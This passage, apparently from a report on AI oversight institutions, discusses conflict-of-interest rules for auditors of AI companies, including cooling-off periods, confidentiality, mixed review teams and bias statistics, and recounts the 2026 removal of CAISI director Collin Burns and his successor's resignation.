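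Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for auditors before they start and after they leave. The waiting period before they start has a drawback, because the office wants alumni for their knowledge of current practice, and that knowledge goes out of date. Someone barred from her old company's cases for two years may know little about its current methods by the time she can work on them. That is tolerable if she works on other companies' cases in the meantime, but barring her from the office entirely for those two years would waste much of her expertise.

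Restrictions on what an expert can do after she leaves reduce the incentive that Tabakovic and Wollmann found among patent examiners. But many such rules forbid only certain contacts and still let her take the job. Robert Khuzami, who helped lead the SEC's reforms after the Madoff fraud, later joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* explains that for a year he could not personally represent the firm's clients before the SEC, but might still advise them behind the scenes. Khuzami insisted that such moves don't weaken enforcement and cited a study of SEC lawyers' careers. POGO replied that the effects may be too subtle for that kind of study to detect.

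An AI office could go further and bar its specialists for a year from working for any company they investigated. It would probably have to pay them for that year, since few researchers could afford to refuse most of the relevant employers. At the $350,000 salary assumed earlier, this would double the cost of someone who stayed for one year and add 25% to the cost of someone who stayed for four. A private office in California probably couldn't enforce the ban, because section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids most agreements that keep someone from working in a lawful occupation. The office could still enforce a promise to keep case information confidential.

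### Rivals' secrets and mixed teams

A former AI company employee who later returns to a developer could take a rival's secrets with her, as could a secondee. To limit this risk, Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing the most sensitive material with only part of an audit team, at the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having AI systems summarise material too sensitive to share directly.

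For the engineer's training complaint, the alumna might need to see only the reward settings, the dates of changes and a sample of scored answers. A permanent employee of the office could check that these extracts are accurate and omit nothing important. An AI summary would need the same check, given how much GPT-5.6 Sol missed in METR's inquiry at OpenAI. But the alumna may not notice that another setting caused the fault if she doesn't see the rest of the configuration.

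Pairing people from different backgrounds can reduce bias without losing expertise. Suppose the generalist and the alumnus from the earlier example both judge all 100 concerns and make mistakes independently. They will disagree about 39 on average. If a third person with no ties to the company decides those 39 and is right 80% of the time, the office will miss between five and six founded concerns and wrongly uphold about seven baseless ones. It would miss fewer founded concerns than either reviewer alone and wrongly uphold only about three more baseless ones than the alumnus.

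As on a panel, using several reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes, and two researchers who rely on the same funder may share blind spots even if one works at a university. The reviewers should also write down their first views separately, or the generalist may defer to the person who has trained large models. When no single organisation has all the skills needed, Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or forming a consortium, which could also supply the independent third person.

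Before the assessment begins, the office can tell both the company and the engineer who made the complaint which specialist will assess it, and give them a few days to object. They should have to give reasons, and the office should decide whether to replace the specialist. Otherwise a company could veto every competent person in turn. If the company doesn't object to a specialist whose interests it knows about, it will find it harder to attack her independence after she upholds the complaint.

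An office will usually have too few cases to detect bias from a specialist's record. Suppose she closes 8 of 10 concerns about her former employer and 10 of 20 about other companies. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.24, so chance could easily explain the gap. The concerns about her former employer may also have been weaker. Screening already requires a blind second reading of closed concerns, which is more informative than her record if the second reader has a different background.

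### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026, the US testing centre, then still called CAISI, lost its new director, Collin Burns, within days. Burns was a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), he started work on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday. But Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, describes him as still in the process of joining when the Commerce Department picked somebody else.

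The Post's unnamed sources said officials were concerned about Burns's work for Anthropic, which had been fighting with the administration for months. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Secretary had declared the company a "supply chain risk". One source said some senior White House figures had not heard about the choice of Burns in advance.

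The Commerce Department did not publicly give Burns's background as the reason for removing him. Mitchell reports that an official said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thought it obvious that the White House had removed Burns for his association with Anthropic, and called this "a dumb but predictable own goal". Ball wrote that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job.

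It would have been reasonable to worry that Burns might favour Anthropic. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* notes that Burns had worked there since December 2024, according to his LinkedIn profile. Giving up all his stock, as Ball's account suggests he did, would have removed the clearest financial conflict. Under the one-year rule, he would normally have had to recuse himself from Anthropic's cases until about April 2027 unless he got permission to take part, and a deputy could have handled them. But the director also chooses which companies and risks to examine, so he might have had to recuse himself from some of the most important decisions. The Commerce Department could have decided this was too great a limitation, but it didn't say so.

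The concern that the Post's sources describe seems to have been at least partly political. If the White House removes a director because it dislikes his former employer, that does not mean he failed a conflict-of-interest test. His successor may then avoid findings that help companies the White House dislikes, which would be a new bias that selling shares would not reduce.

The department chose Chris Fall, a scientist who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and then worked at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. He resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, although the department's April statement had called him the centre's "next Director" and mentioned no time limit.

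CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report that the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. According to the same report, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. To keep both its independence and its staff from AI companies, an office should publish its conflict rules before it appoints anyone, apply them before the person gives up a job or shares, and allow dismissal only for stated reasons.
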